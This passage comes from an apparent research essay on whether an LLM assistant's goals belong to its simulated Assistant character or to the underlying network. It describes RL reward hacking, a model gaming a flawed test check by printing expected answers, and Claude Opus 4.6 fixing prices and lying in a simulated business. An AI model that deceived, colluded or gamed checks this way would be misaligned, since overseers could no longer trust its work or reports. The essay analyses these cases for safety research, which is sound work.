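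Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. An author who believes water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, with no secret purpose. Marks and colleagues likewise suggest that the network in the arithmetic example represented the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as someone who knows the answer and as someone who says no to apparent trick questions.

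These explanations are plausible, but they raise Collman's complaint about *Simulators* again. If humanlike behavior counts as evidence for a persona and inhuman behavior counts as a failed attempt to portray one, it's unclear what could count against the account. Marks and colleagues do specify one kind of counterevidence, text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character. They compare this to an author using the digits in a character's dialogue to send coded messages to readers.

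As in the chess test, better performance under another prompt can sometimes rule out limited ability as the explanation for a failure. If an assistant could portray the Assistant character consistently but regularly departed from it when the departure raised its score, an inability to portray the character would be a poor explanation.

The evidence from inside networks may also be one-sided. Marks and colleagues point out that some representations first appear in later training, and that these may be harder to interpret than the ones a network reuses. If so, researchers would mostly find reused representations because they know how to recognize those.

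The character may not be very stable, either. The *'AI mode collapse' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2026 post by nostalgebraist, "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent", whose subtitle describes its observations as subjective. Asking what sort of person the assistant is becomes less useful for predicting its behavior as the assistant becomes less coherent.

### Agency inside or outside the character

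Calling an assistant a simulacrum doesn't settle whether it's an agent, because janus always accepted that simulacra can have goals. An assistant that searches through a company's code, plans a repair and tests it is behaving like an agent. The disagreement is about whether the goals belong to the simulated character or to something else in the network.

Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of how the network relates to the Assistant. In one, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no plans for it. In the other, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character accounts for an assistant's behavior.

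The difference matters for safety. If all the goals belong to the character, developers mainly have to make sure the character has good intentions, and they can use what people know about human personalities to do so. But a goal outside the character could persist no matter how honest and kind the character was.

The best argument for the operating-system view is that it explains, with very few assumptions, both why bad behavior spreads and why changing the request prevents it. Researchers have found characters inside these networks and changed the assistant's behavior by adjusting them, and they can explain those results without assuming a second set of goals. nostalgebraist had argued in their review that people worried about AI were overlooking a simpler danger, that AI characters would do bad things "for recognizable, human reasons".

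The best argument that the network itself is goal-directed is that RL lets the model's output affect what it is trained on. janus had argued against a goal-directed network on the grounds that the model's output never affects the text it has to predict. In RL, the model writes the text that earns the score, so training can reward anything that raises the score, including steering. A network that pursued a high score under every prompt could do well in training whether or not the Assistant had that goal. Weakening the penalty for diverging from the base model also reduces the influence of what people in the training text would have done.

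Training can push a model toward a high score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models have flaws that language models can learn to exploit, and Gao and colleagues' experiment showed that a higher score need not mean better text. But this doesn't show that a network wants reward. A commenter on janus's essay asked why janus was so confident that RL creates agents, and wished the essay had more clearly rejected the idea that a trained network aims at reward. RL strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, and that computation might simulate a programmer who takes pride in careful work and never thinks about scores.

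Bad behavior alone often can't distinguish the two views. When told to maximize profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. A network that had learned to pursue high scores might do this, but so might a character based on the ruthless businesspeople in the model's training text.

A better test would vary the character while keeping the same opportunity to cheat. Suppose a programming task has a flawed automatic check that a model could pass by printing the expected answers instead of solving the task. After confirming that the model can solve the task honestly, researchers could have it write the program once as a scrupulous engineer and once as a lazy one. If the character determines whether the model cheats, the lazy engineer should cheat much more often. If both cheated equally often, and both stopped when the researchers removed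 the check, the cheating would be hard to attribute to either character. The Assistant's habits could still carry over into both roles, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with a version of the model whose Assistant reliably refuses to cheat when it isn't playing another character.
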